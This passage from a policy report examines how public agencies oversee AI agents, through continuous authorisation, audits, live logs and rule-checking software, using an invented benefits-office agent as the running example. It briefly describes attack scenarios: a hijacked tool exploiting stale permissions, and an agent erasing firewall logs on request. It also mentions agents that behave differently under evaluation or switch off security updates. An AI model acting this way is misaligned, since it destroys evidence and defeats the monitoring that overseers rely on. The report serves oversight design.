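GSA is an example of this approach. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes a single board that governs both data and AI, the Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive Board, or EDGE Board. The agency's deputy administrator chairs the board, which decides how much risk GSA will tolerate. The plan lists 20 senior posts as members, including the chief financial officer and the general counsel.

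Below it, an AI Oversight Committee from ten offices reviews every request to use AI, whether someone wants to try a tool, buy one, do research or put a system into production. GSA previously called this group the AI Safety Team. An older version of GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* described it as a technical team that identified risks and conducted internal audits. (The name has since changed again. President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. GSA's *SI governance* (2026) accordingly lists an SI Oversight Committee.)

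GSA reviews AI systems again after launch. Systems in production are re-registered every year. Adding AI to an existing IT tool reopens its security approval, and a privacy or security incident triggers a reassessment of the AI use. Automated alerts prompt an immediate review when a system departs from the agency's standards.

Only the alerts are continuous, and GSA had not finished building them. Whitman wrote in September 2025 that the agency was still developing a strategy to improve how it monitors the behaviour of AI systems, and was still evaluating monitoring tools for generative AI. The process for stopping a system is also rather cumbersome. The EDGE Board and the chief information officer's office issue a termination order, and an incident team then coordinates the shutdown. This suits a system that has broken the rules better than an agent that is currently entering wrong household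 sizes.

### Continuous authorisation

Government cybersecurity already has a way to turn a one-off authorisation into a continuing check. Before a US agency runs an IT system, a senior official signs an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the security risk. Traditionally, a team collects evidence about the system's defences before the official signs, and the authorisation lasts for a fixed term or until a major change. By the end of the term, the evidence may be very old.

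Under continuous authorisation, the permit has no fixed end date. Software keeps collecting the evidence, such as which version of a program is running, who has access to it and which known weaknesses remain unrepaired. The permit stays valid while the results are within limits the official has agreed. If a result falls outside them, a person has to look at the system and decide whether to repair it, restrict it or withdraw the permit. People still decide what to do about risk, but they do so when the evidence changes rather than on a fixed date.

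In 2024, OMB encouraged agencies to use continuous authorisation more for AI. Vought included continuous authorisation among the cybersecurity policies that agencies had to revisit within 270 days, but did not specify what evidence it should use. He also kept the acceptance of AI risk separate from the security authorisation, so an agency could make the security authorisation continuous without updating its AI impact assessment for years.

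In the benefits office, the cybersecurity unit might agree on three limits with the official who signs: the agent must run on the model version the office tested, have no access to bank details, and change no more than 40 household records a day. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the version no longer matches, so the system automatically stops the agent from changing records. The agent can then only draft changes until someone has tested the new model. This deals with the problem English described.

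Automation also reduces the time and effort needed to consult a separate unit, which were the main argument for moving oversight into operating departments. A central unit watching ten agents, each as busy as the benefits agent, would oversee 30,000 steps a day. If one step in a thousand set off an alert, the unit would have 30 alerts a day, or five hours of work at ten minutes each. With manual referrals at the rate assumed earlier, one step in a hundred, it would have 300 cases a day. The reduction depends entirely on whether the software picks out the right steps.

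For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend something stricter than a continuous permit for the whole system: a central service should verify the agent's identity and authority at every request. In one of their invented scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts up, and nobody checks its permissions again. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on the old approval, the attacker can reach sensitive account functions, and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check at each request could have stopped the attack at the first sensitive function.

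### What these checks miss

Checking permissions more often does not prevent harmful actions that those permissions allow. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent installs security updates on a company's devices and has permission to change files on all of them. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys the evidence an investigator would need. Even without an attacker, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

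Monitoring can also miss an attacker who misuses a trusted agent, because the logs record actions the agent really did carry out and so look legitimate. The logs can be so long and repetitive that the important entries are hard to find, and some of the agent's tools may work outside the part of the system that anyone monitors. Tests are less reliable for agents than for ordinary software because an agent can act differently on the same instruction, and some agents change their behaviour during an evaluation. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, which weakens its advice to rely on existing frameworks.

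The household update would pass every security check described so far, because the agent used its own account, had permission to edit the record and entered a valid number. The cybersecurity unit could find the error only if it also measured whether the agent's changes were correct, for example by counting how often caseworkers or claimants get them reversed. Someone who knows benefits would have to suggest that measure and decide what rate of reversals is alarming. Continuous checks by specialists therefore need the operating department's knowledge, although a caseworker might supply it in a few meetings instead of spending half her week on supervision.

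Until better methods exist, the five countries' agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A benefits office that followed this advice would first have to ask whether an agent should change household records at all.

### How other governments compare

Australia and the United Kingdom helped write the joint security guidance, but their wider arrangements differ from the American ones. Australia's accountable use case owners repeat the impact assessment when necessary, so Australia does not set an annual minimum either.

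The bigger difference is that Australia's June 2026 addendum, which gives advice on real-time monitoring, is specifically about government agencies' own use of AI agents. Vought's memorandum covers autonomous systems but has no separate rules for agents. It was issued in April 2025, before most agencies were considering AI agents.

British service assessments are tied more to particular events, such as a launch. They are demanding, but badly suited to an agent whose supplier updates the model every few months. Singapore's framework for agents, which is guidance for organisations in general, has no comparable check before launch. It puts more weight on what happens later, such as audits of the human oversight.

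Of the four, Australia comes closest to continuous oversight on paper. But it only recommends real-time monitoring, and a security unit could follow that recommendation without measuring whether the agent's decisions are right.

### Whether agencies carry out the rules they have

The proposal assumes that the existing structures work, but a 2023 study that Langevin cites gives reason to doubt it. Its researchers could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions that the main federal AI rules of the time required of agencies. Nearly half of the agencies had not published their inventory of AI uses, though they demonstrably used machine learning.

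The study predates both memoranda, so it cannot show how well either worked. Agencies may also have taken steps that left no public record. But the missing inventories are hard to excuse, because the purpose was to publish them.

Later evidence is better but still patchy. Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish plans for complying with Vought's memorandum. FedScoop found roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies, but neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. Some agencies may simply have been late. FedScoop counted documents, whereas the 2023 study counted many kinds of action, so the newer figures do not show whether compliance has risen above 40%.

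Even GSA, which helps other agencies adopt AI, missed its planned date of 29 December 2025 for issuing a new AI directive and signed it ten weeks later, on 11 March (GSA, 2026). Smaller bodies were further behind. Langevin found that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a criminal justice agency with few resources, was still developing its waiver policy and the procedures of its governance body. The Labor Department already had an assessment form that assigns each AI use to a risk category.

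Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using the systems that fell short. A month later, respondents to the survey of technology executives still complained that oversight policies were inadequate and that their agencies had put far too little governance into practice given how important they considered it. The survey's sponsor, ServiceNow, is a software company with an interest in the results, but the complaint is consistent with the other evidence.

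This record counts against the claim that existing structures are ready for agents. New ones would not necessarily do better, because an agency that struggles to list its AI systems would also struggle to find and train a supervisor for each. With either structure, the agency needs an inventory first, because no unit can monitor an agent it does not know about.

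## The case for independent review from outside the operating body

Under current US rules, the official responsible for a department's results can also be the one who accepts the risk of its AI system. Supporters of independent review want outsiders to make more of that judgement. Some want outsiders to decide before a public body adopts a system, and others want them to keep checking it while it runs.

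### Approval by a council or the public

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues against relying on a judge or caseworker to check each decision as the algorithm makes it, because people are mostly bad at such checking, and requiring it makes a poor system look safe and leaves front-line staff to take the blame. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put an unreliable system into use.

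He would replace this reliance on individuals with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report to justify using the algorithm at all. It has to show four things:

- The use does not cross a "red line". Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became.
- The decision suits an algorithm, which means that it follows rules and needs little individual discretion.
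- The algorithm is trustworthy. The agency has tested it for accuracy and fairness on this particular task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.
- Staff can in fact oversee it, and the agency has experiments to prove this.

The experiments would start with members of the public in a lab, which is quick and cheap, and then move on to the staff who would use the system. Green assumes that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. The benefits office could give its caseworkers old cases with planted household errors and count how many they catch. Green would want the results before the office decided to use the agent, whereas the invented agent supervisor practised on cases like these only after that decision.

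In the second stage, the agency publishes its report for democratic review. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance on surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a city department to describe the proposed use, its impacts and how the department will govern it. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting, then approves or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests something like notice and comment, the usual US procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them in the final version. These models differ more than Green acknowledges. A council can reject a proposal, but under notice and comment the agency still makes the decision, although a court may later ask whether it took the comments seriously.

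Green was writing about algorithms such as risk scores, before governments used agents. A council that approves the benefits agent in March approves a specific model with specific tools. By December the supplier may have replaced the model twice, and the office may have connected the agent to its payment software. Green's proposal does require a plan for monitoring human oversight after adoption, such as tracking how often staff override the algorithm and whether this varies by race, but that plan mostly covers how people respond to the system. He does not say which changes to the system would require the council to review it again.

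Sending every change back for a new vote would be unworkable. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) points out that US regulators took three years and handled 700,000 comments to change one number in an air quality standard. A vote before adoption can still settle whether the office may use an agent for this work, which records it may touch and which actions need a person's approval. These limits can stay in place when the model changes. Somebody also has to decide when the system has changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

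### The Model and System Dossier

US courts review an agency's decision by reading the administrative record, which contains the information the agency considered, the alternatives it weighed and its reasons. An AI system's reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people cannot yet interpret. Caputo therefore proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record whenever an agency adopts an AI system it will rely on to make regulations or decide individual cases. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a long dossier, unlike one that sorts the mail.

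Much of the Dossier resembles the impact assessment that US agencies already write for high-impact AI. It covers the system's purpose, its data, its test results, who is responsible for it, and any limits the supplier's contract places on outside inspection. It also describes attempts to make the system fail and what anyone can reconstruct about a single decision.

Two parts would keep the Dossier up to date. The monitoring plan sets out how the agency will notice that the system is getting worse, what result triggers a review, and what the agency will do then. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID claims badly. The change log lists each retraining, new data source or other change, with the reason for it. An auditor can use it to check whether the tests in the Dossier still describe the system in use.

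The Dossier would also have legal force. Someone who lost a benefit could argue in court that the agency's testing or monitoring was inadequate, or that the agency ignored a known fault.

### When an update counts as a new decision

Most updates would go into the change log. An agency would have to do more after a "material model change", one that significantly affects outcomes, the system's reasoning or the people it deals with. Caputo lists four factors: whether the rate of approvals and refusals shifts, whether the result now depends on different facts, whether some groups fare worse than before, and whether the system has a new basic structure.

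The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the benefits office now lets its agent decide simple claims for housing support. The agent decides 2,000 claims a month and refuses 10% of them. The supplier updates the underlying model, and refusals rise to 13%, which is 60 more a month.

Caputo proposes defining a threshold for such shifts in advance. If the threshold is two percentage points, the update is presumed material, but if it is five, the change in the refusal rate does not count. Caputo does not say who should set the threshold. An office that dislikes interruptions would choose a high threshold, so a council that approves the agent should probably approve the threshold too.

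The office also has to rule out chance. On one day with 100 claims, 13 refusals instead of 10 could easily be chance, but 260 instead of 200 over a month is very unlikely to be. It is better to run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past claims before switching. The office then learns the effect before anyone loses money, provided its contract stops the supplier from replacing the model without warning.

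The comparison would also show who is affected. Suppose 500 of 2,000 claimants have irregular earnings, and their refusal rate has risen from 10% to 22% while everyone else's is still 10%. All 60 extra refusals fall on those 500 people, but the overall refusal rate of 13% would not show this.

The office then looks for the cause and finds that the old version asked claimants for a missing payslip, whereas the new version refuses the claim. Caputo suggests looking for such shifts with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, though he concedes that they give only limited insight into large models. In this case, reading a few dozen refusals would probably be enough. The office may have to ask the supplier whether the model's structure has changed, but the update is already material on the other three factors.

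The office would then have to update the Dossier, give notice of the change and explain its expected impact. Caputo describes this as lighter than full notice and comment. But he argues that an agency whose model change materially alters the standard it applies has amended its rule, and must follow the ordinary procedure for amendments. "No payslip, no support" looks very much like a new rule. The office would need to know whether to announce the change or hold a long consultation, and Caputo's four factors do not settle that.

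The test also cannot show which version is right. The old one may have paid people who were not eligible, so caseworkers have to decide the disputed claims. The refusal rate can hide changes. If the new version wrongly refused 60 people and wrongly accepted 60 others, the rate would stay at 10% while 120 people got a different answer. An agent that has misread temporary absences since its first day would never trigger the test, because nothing about it has changed. Only the original evaluation or a later audit could catch that error.

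### Why courts would defer to an audit

Because judges cannot evaluate a language model, Caputo proposes that they rely on audits instead, an approach he calls "deference to audit". A court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had compiled the Dossier, tested the system, kept its logs and obtained independent confirmation that it met the audit standards. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped these steps, which would give agencies an incentive to submit to audits.

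A claimant could still overturn the presumption by pointing to a specific flaw, such as the jump from 10% to 22% among people with irregular earnings, if the audit had missed it. A general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would fail. If the claimant won, the court could cancel the decisions or send the matter back for the office to fix. Caputo leans towards sending it back when a system handles huge numbers of cases, because cancelling every decision would also create uncertainty for people the flaw never affected. But he accepts that a court may have to cancel the decisions if the system systematically refused eligible people. The court could also issue a narrow order, such as telling the office to reconsider the 110 monthly refusals in the affected group.

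Green argues that human oversight lends legitimacy to bad systems. A weak audit could do the same, and could also lead a court to presume in the system's favour. The claimant in the example can only win if somebody has calculated refusal rates for people with irregular earnings. If the office never measured those rates, its Dossier would be in good order but would not contain the evidence the claimant needs.

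Caputo acknowledges that his proposal fails unless the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, the Dossier becomes another layer of paperwork in a government that he thinks already has too many. He expects the cost to stay down because one evaluation can cover thousands of decisions and auditors can automate and reuse their tests. But he gives no figures, and auditors would have to repeat many of those tests for an agent whose supplier changes the model every few months.

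### Who would do the auditing

Caputo wants three kinds of institution to work together: audit units inside agencies, external government auditors, and a central office that reviews high-impact systems.

An internal audit unit is closest to the work and could read an agent's activity log every day. But Caputo warns that it may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams it examines. The unit could still prepare the evidence that outside reviewers need.

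The external auditors are the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the inspectors general, each of whom oversees a particular agency. The U.S. Code entitles an inspector general to timely access to all of the agency's records, unless a statute expressly limits it. The agency head has general supervision of the inspector general but may not stop an audit, according to the Inspector General Act as published by HUD OIG, the housing department's inspector general. Enforcement is weak because inspectors general cannot subpoena a federal agency. When someone unreasonably refuses them a record, they report it to the agency head, who may have ordered the refusal.

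Inspectors general also cannot order an agency to fix anything. The agency head has six months to decide what to do about an audit's recommendations and should finish acting on them within 12 months of the report. If the agency misses that deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in reports to Congress. U.S. Code provisions on their reports also require inspectors general to post recommendations for corrective action online within three days of sending them to the agency head.

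GAO has a similar mix of wide access and weak powers. It may evaluate a programme on its own initiative, and must do so if either house of Congress orders it or a responsible committee asks. But it can only recommend changes. In April 2026, GAO made six recommendations to the Treasury bureau that runs federal payments, after finding gaps in its security and privacy controls. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others, and by September it had implemented none of them.

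The central office does not exist yet. Caputo compares it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews important regulations, and suggests putting it in that office or elsewhere in OMB. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. If each high-impact use took one reviewer two weeks, the central office would need about 20 reviewers for a year. A reviewer in OMB would be independent of the benefits office but not of the administration, and would answer to the same director who told agencies to speed up their use of AI.

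Caputo does not define the central office's powers, so the last row of the table is partly a guess.

| Body | What it can see | How often | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit unit | Whatever the agency head allows, including live logs | As often as the agency wants | Only what the agency head delegates |
| Inspector general | By law, nearly all of the agency's records | When it opens an audit or investigation | No changes; it makes recommendations that the agency must answer |
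| GAO | By law, the agency records it needs, with some exceptions | On its own initiative or when Congress asks | No changes; it makes recommendations and can sue for records |
| Central review office (proposed) | Probably the Dossier and its test results | Probably at adoption and after material changes | Undecided, but it could include delaying a launch |

Neither external auditor can switch off an agent. A court can order an agency to change what it does, but only after somebody has sued.

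### What happens when agencies withhold records

Outside reviewers usually start late and depend on the agency for access. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, shows how serious these problems can be. The audit covered access to government systems by people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), not by AI agents. President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and make government more efficient, and his order told agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and systems. Members of Congress then asked GAO to find out which systems the DOGE teams could enter and whether they had followed the security rules.

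GAO spent 18 months on these questions at six agencies. Four of them reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. But GAO could not determine whether the team members could view or change that information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to its requests about system access. Only three agencies supplied any information about their security controls, and it was incomplete. The Education Department, for example, produced signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth.

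The consumer finance bureau and the securities regulator told GAO that they had found no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams. MeriTalk reported that GAO could not check this because the agencies did not give it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity. An auditor of AI agents would need similar records showing which systems an agent could enter, what it could change and what it did.

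Three of the agencies gave pending litigation or the nature of the information as their reason. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), the general counsel of NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, denied that GAO could conduct an audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party. GAO replied that it had ample authority. The statute does not list ranking members among those who can require an evaluation, but it lets GAO start one on its own initiative.

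There were other disputes of this kind. In August, GAO could not establish whether DOGE staff had completed required ethics training, because the Executive Office of the President and ten agencies had not provided all the records it requested, MeriTalk reported. The housing department did not answer GAO's requests in a separate audit of its services, which also ended in September. Meanwhile, the department was introducing an AI tool to review every spending decision by its grant recipients, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services*.

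GAO can review an agency effectively when it gets the records. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO examined access request forms and approvals, interviewed staff, and learned that the board had created accounts for two DOGE team members who never collected their laptops. GAO therefore found no evidence that they had entered the systems between April and July 2025. Even this successful audit came out nine months after the period it covered. During a delay that long, a benefits agent that wrongly refused 60 people a month would have refused 540.

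Auditors can avoid the access problem by testing a service from outside. FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* reports that GAO staff, writing as members of the public, told 23 agencies about websites and forms that people with disabilities could not use. Nine agencies had not fixed the problem by May 2026. An auditor could send questions to the benefits agent in the same way. But this would not have exposed the faulty household update, because only someone with access to the record could see it.

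### Standing access and live logs

Supporters of outside review can reply that the public body should give auditors permanent, read-only access to the activity log before the agent starts work, so that they receive each entry as the agent acts without having to ask for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the general idea. Its auditability principle is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions both while it works and afterwards.

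A legal right to see records would add little on its own in the United States, because GAO already has one. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, when an agency withholds a record, GAO can write to the agency head, who has 20 days to respond. GAO can then report the refusal to the President and Congress, but must wait another 20 days before suing. The benefits agent, at 3,000 steps each working day, would take more than 80,000 steps in those 40 days. The President or the director of OMB can also block a lawsuit over certain records, such as internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

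At present, an agency can keep auditors out by leaving a letter unanswered. If the auditors had a live feed, the agency would have to cut it off, and they would notice at once. The agency could also allow the AI agent to change records only while the feed is running, much as continuous authorisation depends on fresh security evidence. An agency head determined to keep auditors out could still remove that rule, but not without people noticing.

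The feed is only as reliable as the records in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a statement about an agent until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. "A person approves every external email" is too vague. In the paper's constructed example, a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The agent's own log shows the confirmation, but the firm's policy requires an approval on a separate server for that recipient and that attachment. The server has no such approval, so the email broke the policy.

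The benefits office might similarly tell auditors that a caseworker approved every household change in June. To check this, they would need the approval system's records and the case database's list of changes, as well as the agent's log. If the database showed 412 changes and the approval system 400 (also invented numbers), at least 12 changes went through without approval. An auditor with only the agent's log might miss them, because a digital signature can show that nobody altered an entry but not that the agent recorded every action. Auditors also cannot tell from any log whether the caseworker understood what she approved.

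The EU's AI Act will require some of this recording. High-risk systems will have to allow automatic logging of events, from December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. As Zhao notes, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) scores such arrangements from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether auditor and agent share components such as the underlying model, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. The lowest of the three scores becomes the overall grade. An audit earns a 3 for control only if someone other than the audited body appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable access rights. GAO would do well on appointment, but if it relied on logs that the agent's supplier could alter, the audit would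 get at most a 1 overall. Outside copies of the log help because they expose later tampering.

In one model, an internal audit that combines a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the supplier's logs finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a formula with assumed inputs, so it illustrates how shared weaknesses can multiply but is not an estimate of how well a real audit unit performs.

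Live access also requires someone outside the agency to review what the agents do. GAO could not read every step of every federal agent, so it would have to take samples or investigate complaints and unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in refusals. It would still lack the power to stop an agent, and for good reason, because an auditor that decided when an agent may run would later have to audit its own decision. An outside reviewer can warn the benefits office on the day refusals rise, but someone in the office has to be willing to act on the warning.

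## The case for supervising agents mostly with software

If officials spent one minute checking each of the benefits agent's 3,000 daily steps, they would need 50 hours a day, a full day's work for about seven people. A ministry with fifty such agents would need more than 350 people. Some reformers conclude that only software can check actions this quickly. They would have programs check every action as it happens, while people set the limits in advance and handle the exceptions.

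### Why people cannot keep up

Speed matters as well as volume. In the housing case, the agent saves the wrong household size and the payment software recalculates the claimant's support moments later. An official who reads about the change ten minutes later can only correct it. A program can hold the change for a fraction of a second, check it against a rule, and then block it or let it through. It also applies the rule the same way from the first step of the day to the last. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, examines failures such as oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

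*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues more broadly that static rules, with accountability applied afterwards, stop working once agents exercise judgement at machine speed. But it is mainly concerned with whether people remain relevant at all, and handing supervision to software as well does not obviously help keep them relevant.

The caseload will probably grow. Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, described "agentic flooding" in a November 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*. People already use AI to file unprecedented numbers of grant applications and public records requests, and he expects their agents to deal with government services directly. Rystrøm and colleagues also think demand for public services may rise substantially as agents make it easier to apply. Ilves said the average age of doctors, teachers and back-office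 staff is over 50 in much of the rich world, so many will soon retire. If overseeing each case takes a fixed number of minutes, a shrinking staff cannot keep up with a growing caseload.

### What *The Agentic State* proposes

In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) imagine officials who set targets, oversee high-value decisions and take the cases that are too complex or unusual for an agent, instead of moving cases along by hand. One example is an agent that processes routine benefit claims with more than 97% accuracy and explains its decisions in plain language. They also ask when a person's review becomes "an unnecessary overhead", and whether in some fields an office should have to justify requiring one.

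For the government's own agents, Ilves and colleagues propose a central register that records what each agent may do, which of its changes have been reversed, and how to switch it off. Each agent has a signed digital identity and a "delegation token", a credential that states whom the agent may act for, on which tasks and for how long. Governments can rent computing power and develop shared components with companies. But the register, the rules written as code, the audit mechanisms and the kill switches must stay publicly owned, because they determine what agents may do and how people can contest it.

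The proposals for real-time compliance concern regulated companies. At present, a certificate may show only that a company followed the rules on one day two years ago. Ilves and colleagues would let an AI agent scan the company's live internal data and send the regulator a yes or no answer without handing over the data. The regulator is separate from the company and has its own reasons to doubt the answer. A benefits office that monitors its own agent has no separate body in that role, so the case for live compliance in companies does not automatically apply to it. Ilves and colleagues leave open how governments might first use such tools on themselves, for example in procurement.

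According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, the expanded version of October 2025 also separates regulatory compliance, one of six areas in which agents deliver results, from agent governance, one of six foundations for everything else. Agent governance includes cryptographic audit trails, structured explanations of agents' decisions and clear routes to a person. *Vision Paper*, yamenajjour's summary of the same version, adds that a legal framework would link agents' actions to authorised officials.

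These are still proposals. The May 2025 version explicitly excludes in-depth coverage of AI governance and safety. In November 2026, Ilves told a Ukrainian news outlet that his initiative was tracking hundreds of cases of governments introducing agents, but he didn't think any country had yet made the full change (РБК-Україна's *Україна серед п'яти країн, що найактивніше експериментують з агентною державою*).

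### The view from an agency short of staff

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, supports a more modest version for practical reasons. At the October 2026 conference, he called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" and blamed cuts in staff and contract support, Will reported. He wants the tools to do the work and then report back to people.

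Rojas would give agents "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks, and had a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. The department would monitor its networks and tools continuously on zero-trust principles, which means no user or program counts as safe just because it is already inside.

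These conditions mostly contain an agent. A narrow role limits the damage it can do, and network monitoring can show when it contacts a system it has no reason to use. But neither would reveal a wrong household size. Rojas also said the approach needs better tools from suppliers and thinking that his department is still developing. A staff shortage explains why an agency would want software to supervise agents, but it isn't evidence that the software is good enough.

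Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. He considers AI a security threat already, and said that protections people thought were extremely secure "become meaningless". He compared the situation to giving a gun to a child, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences.

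If Phogat is right about the defences, Rojas's buffer network is much less useful. But having a person approve an agent's actions would not keep intruders out of the network either, and the Agriculture Department would still lack the staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, also relies on continuous monitoring, but uses only specific models so that it can trust their output.

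### The parts of the system, applied to the benefits agent

As with the other proposals, the office has to start with a register. Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders*, a consultancy's advice to companies, recommends recording each agent's permissions, degree of autonomy, owner, stage of development and permitted models. The benefits agent's entry would show that it edits household records and that the head of benefits owns it. If the central specialist finds that the agent treats every absence as a departure, they can use the register to find other agents that edit such records and may have the same fault.

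Each agent then needs its own identity and permissions. Estonia's plan to register agents that act for private individuals, not for the state, shows why a list is not enough. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, objected that registration achieves nothing without a strong way for the agent to prove its identity, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Liisa Pakosta, who contributed to the October version of *The Agentic State* as Estonia's justice and digital minister, wants a code confirming that an agent had authority to act for a particular person, at that moment and within those limits, as she writes in *AI agent accountability needs to be clear out of the gate*.

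The benefits agent's credential could cover one claimant's file and expire when the enquiry closes. An attacker who took over the agent during that enquiry could reach only that file instead of the whole database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends narrowing the permissions each time one agent passes part of a job to another. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires federal agencies to give each agent a unique identity and only the access it needs. The agency also warns that an agent can keep its access if nobody decommissions it properly. The faulty household update would have passed these checks too.

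The next safeguard is a set of rules that a program outside the agent checks before each action. The program compares the proposed action with the rules and returns one of three answers: allow, review or deny. These are invented rules for the benefits office:

| What the agent proposes | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt street name | The agent may correct an address if the postcode stays the same | Allow |
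| Remove an adult from a household | An official must approve any change that lowers a payment | Review |
| Change the account that receives the money | The agent may never change bank details | Deny |

When the agent tries to record that the claimant's son has left, the program runs a trial calculation in the payment software. The payment would fall, so the program holds the change until an official reads the claimant's message and rejects the change. In this invented example, the agent supervisor used to check all 20 household changes a day. If eight of them lower a payment, she now checks only those, which takes 24 minutes instead of an hour. At 3,000 enquiries a day, she would need four hours instead of ten. This depends on whether the older payment software can run a trial calculation.

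*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also proposes limits on each agent's steps, spending, time and scope. Each group of agents would have a circuit breaker that stops them under conditions the institution sets in advance, saves the state of their work and writes a record.

Most agent systems have no component that can block, repair or certify an action before it happens, according to GMU CARE (2026), a group at George Mason University. Even in Australia, approvals that an agent cannot bypass are only recommended. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) describes a promising approach called Governance-as-a-Service, a separate layer that checks and constrains an agent's actions without altering the underlying model. In experiments, it blocked high-risk actions and the agents still produced their results. A benefits office would need a harder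 test, because its most damaging changes can look routine.

Some faults become visible only across many cases, so the software also sends alerts. It might send one if the agent normally removes five people a day from households and suddenly removes fifteen. The Digital Transformation Agency requires continuous monitoring of each agent but gives agencies much freedom over what to monitor. It suggests watching for agents that drift from their goals, exceed their permissions or get errors from their tools. It also recommends, but does not require, a central control tower with live information on all agents. Like the overall refusal rate, an alert based on an average can miss errors that affect one group.

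Finally, each alert has to reach a named official who can act on it. In the benefits office, the agent supervisor could take alerts during the day and an on-call colleague at night. The office would also decide what happens if neither responds. For example, after 30 minutes the agent might lose its power to change household records but continue to answer questions. GMU CARE lists the failure to plan escalation in advance as a recurring gap in how organisations deploy agents.

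### Who writes the rules and who answers for them

Supervising agents with software moves important decisions from caseworkers to the people who write the rules. A caseworker who misjudges an absence harms one household, but a wrong rule affects every household it covers until someone corrects it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the institution ownership of the rules and requires a record of each change.

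The benefits office should therefore not leave the rules to its IT staff or its supplier. A benefits expert could draft a rule, a lawyer could compare it with the statute, and a programmer could turn it into code and test it on old cases. The head of benefits would then approve it. The office would keep every earlier version so that it could find out when a mistake began, and so that there would be a record if a later government rewrote the rules for its own purposes.

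Each type of alert also needs an owner. The benefits department should receive alerts about wrong payments, and the cybersecurity unit should receive alerts about unusual access. If both receive every alert, each can assume that the other is dealing with it.

The monitor can wrongly block a sound change, which may delay a claimant's money, or let a bad one through. Ilves and colleagues would legally link every agent to a responsible person or institution, whereas the Digital Transformation Agency requires a person. Both address responsibility for the agent, so an office still has to decide who answers for the monitor. It could hold the head of benefits responsible for a badly chosen rule, IT for a check that failed to run, and the official on duty for an alert left unread. The head of benefits should answer to the claimant for the payment in every case, so that she doesn't have to work out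 which of these happened.

### Legal standards are hard to write as rules

A program that can count the weeks of a training course cannot easily decide whether a son who has rented a room near the college still lives with his mother. Ilves and colleagues acknowledge that governments generally publish their laws as prose and that "law as code" has not been widely adopted.

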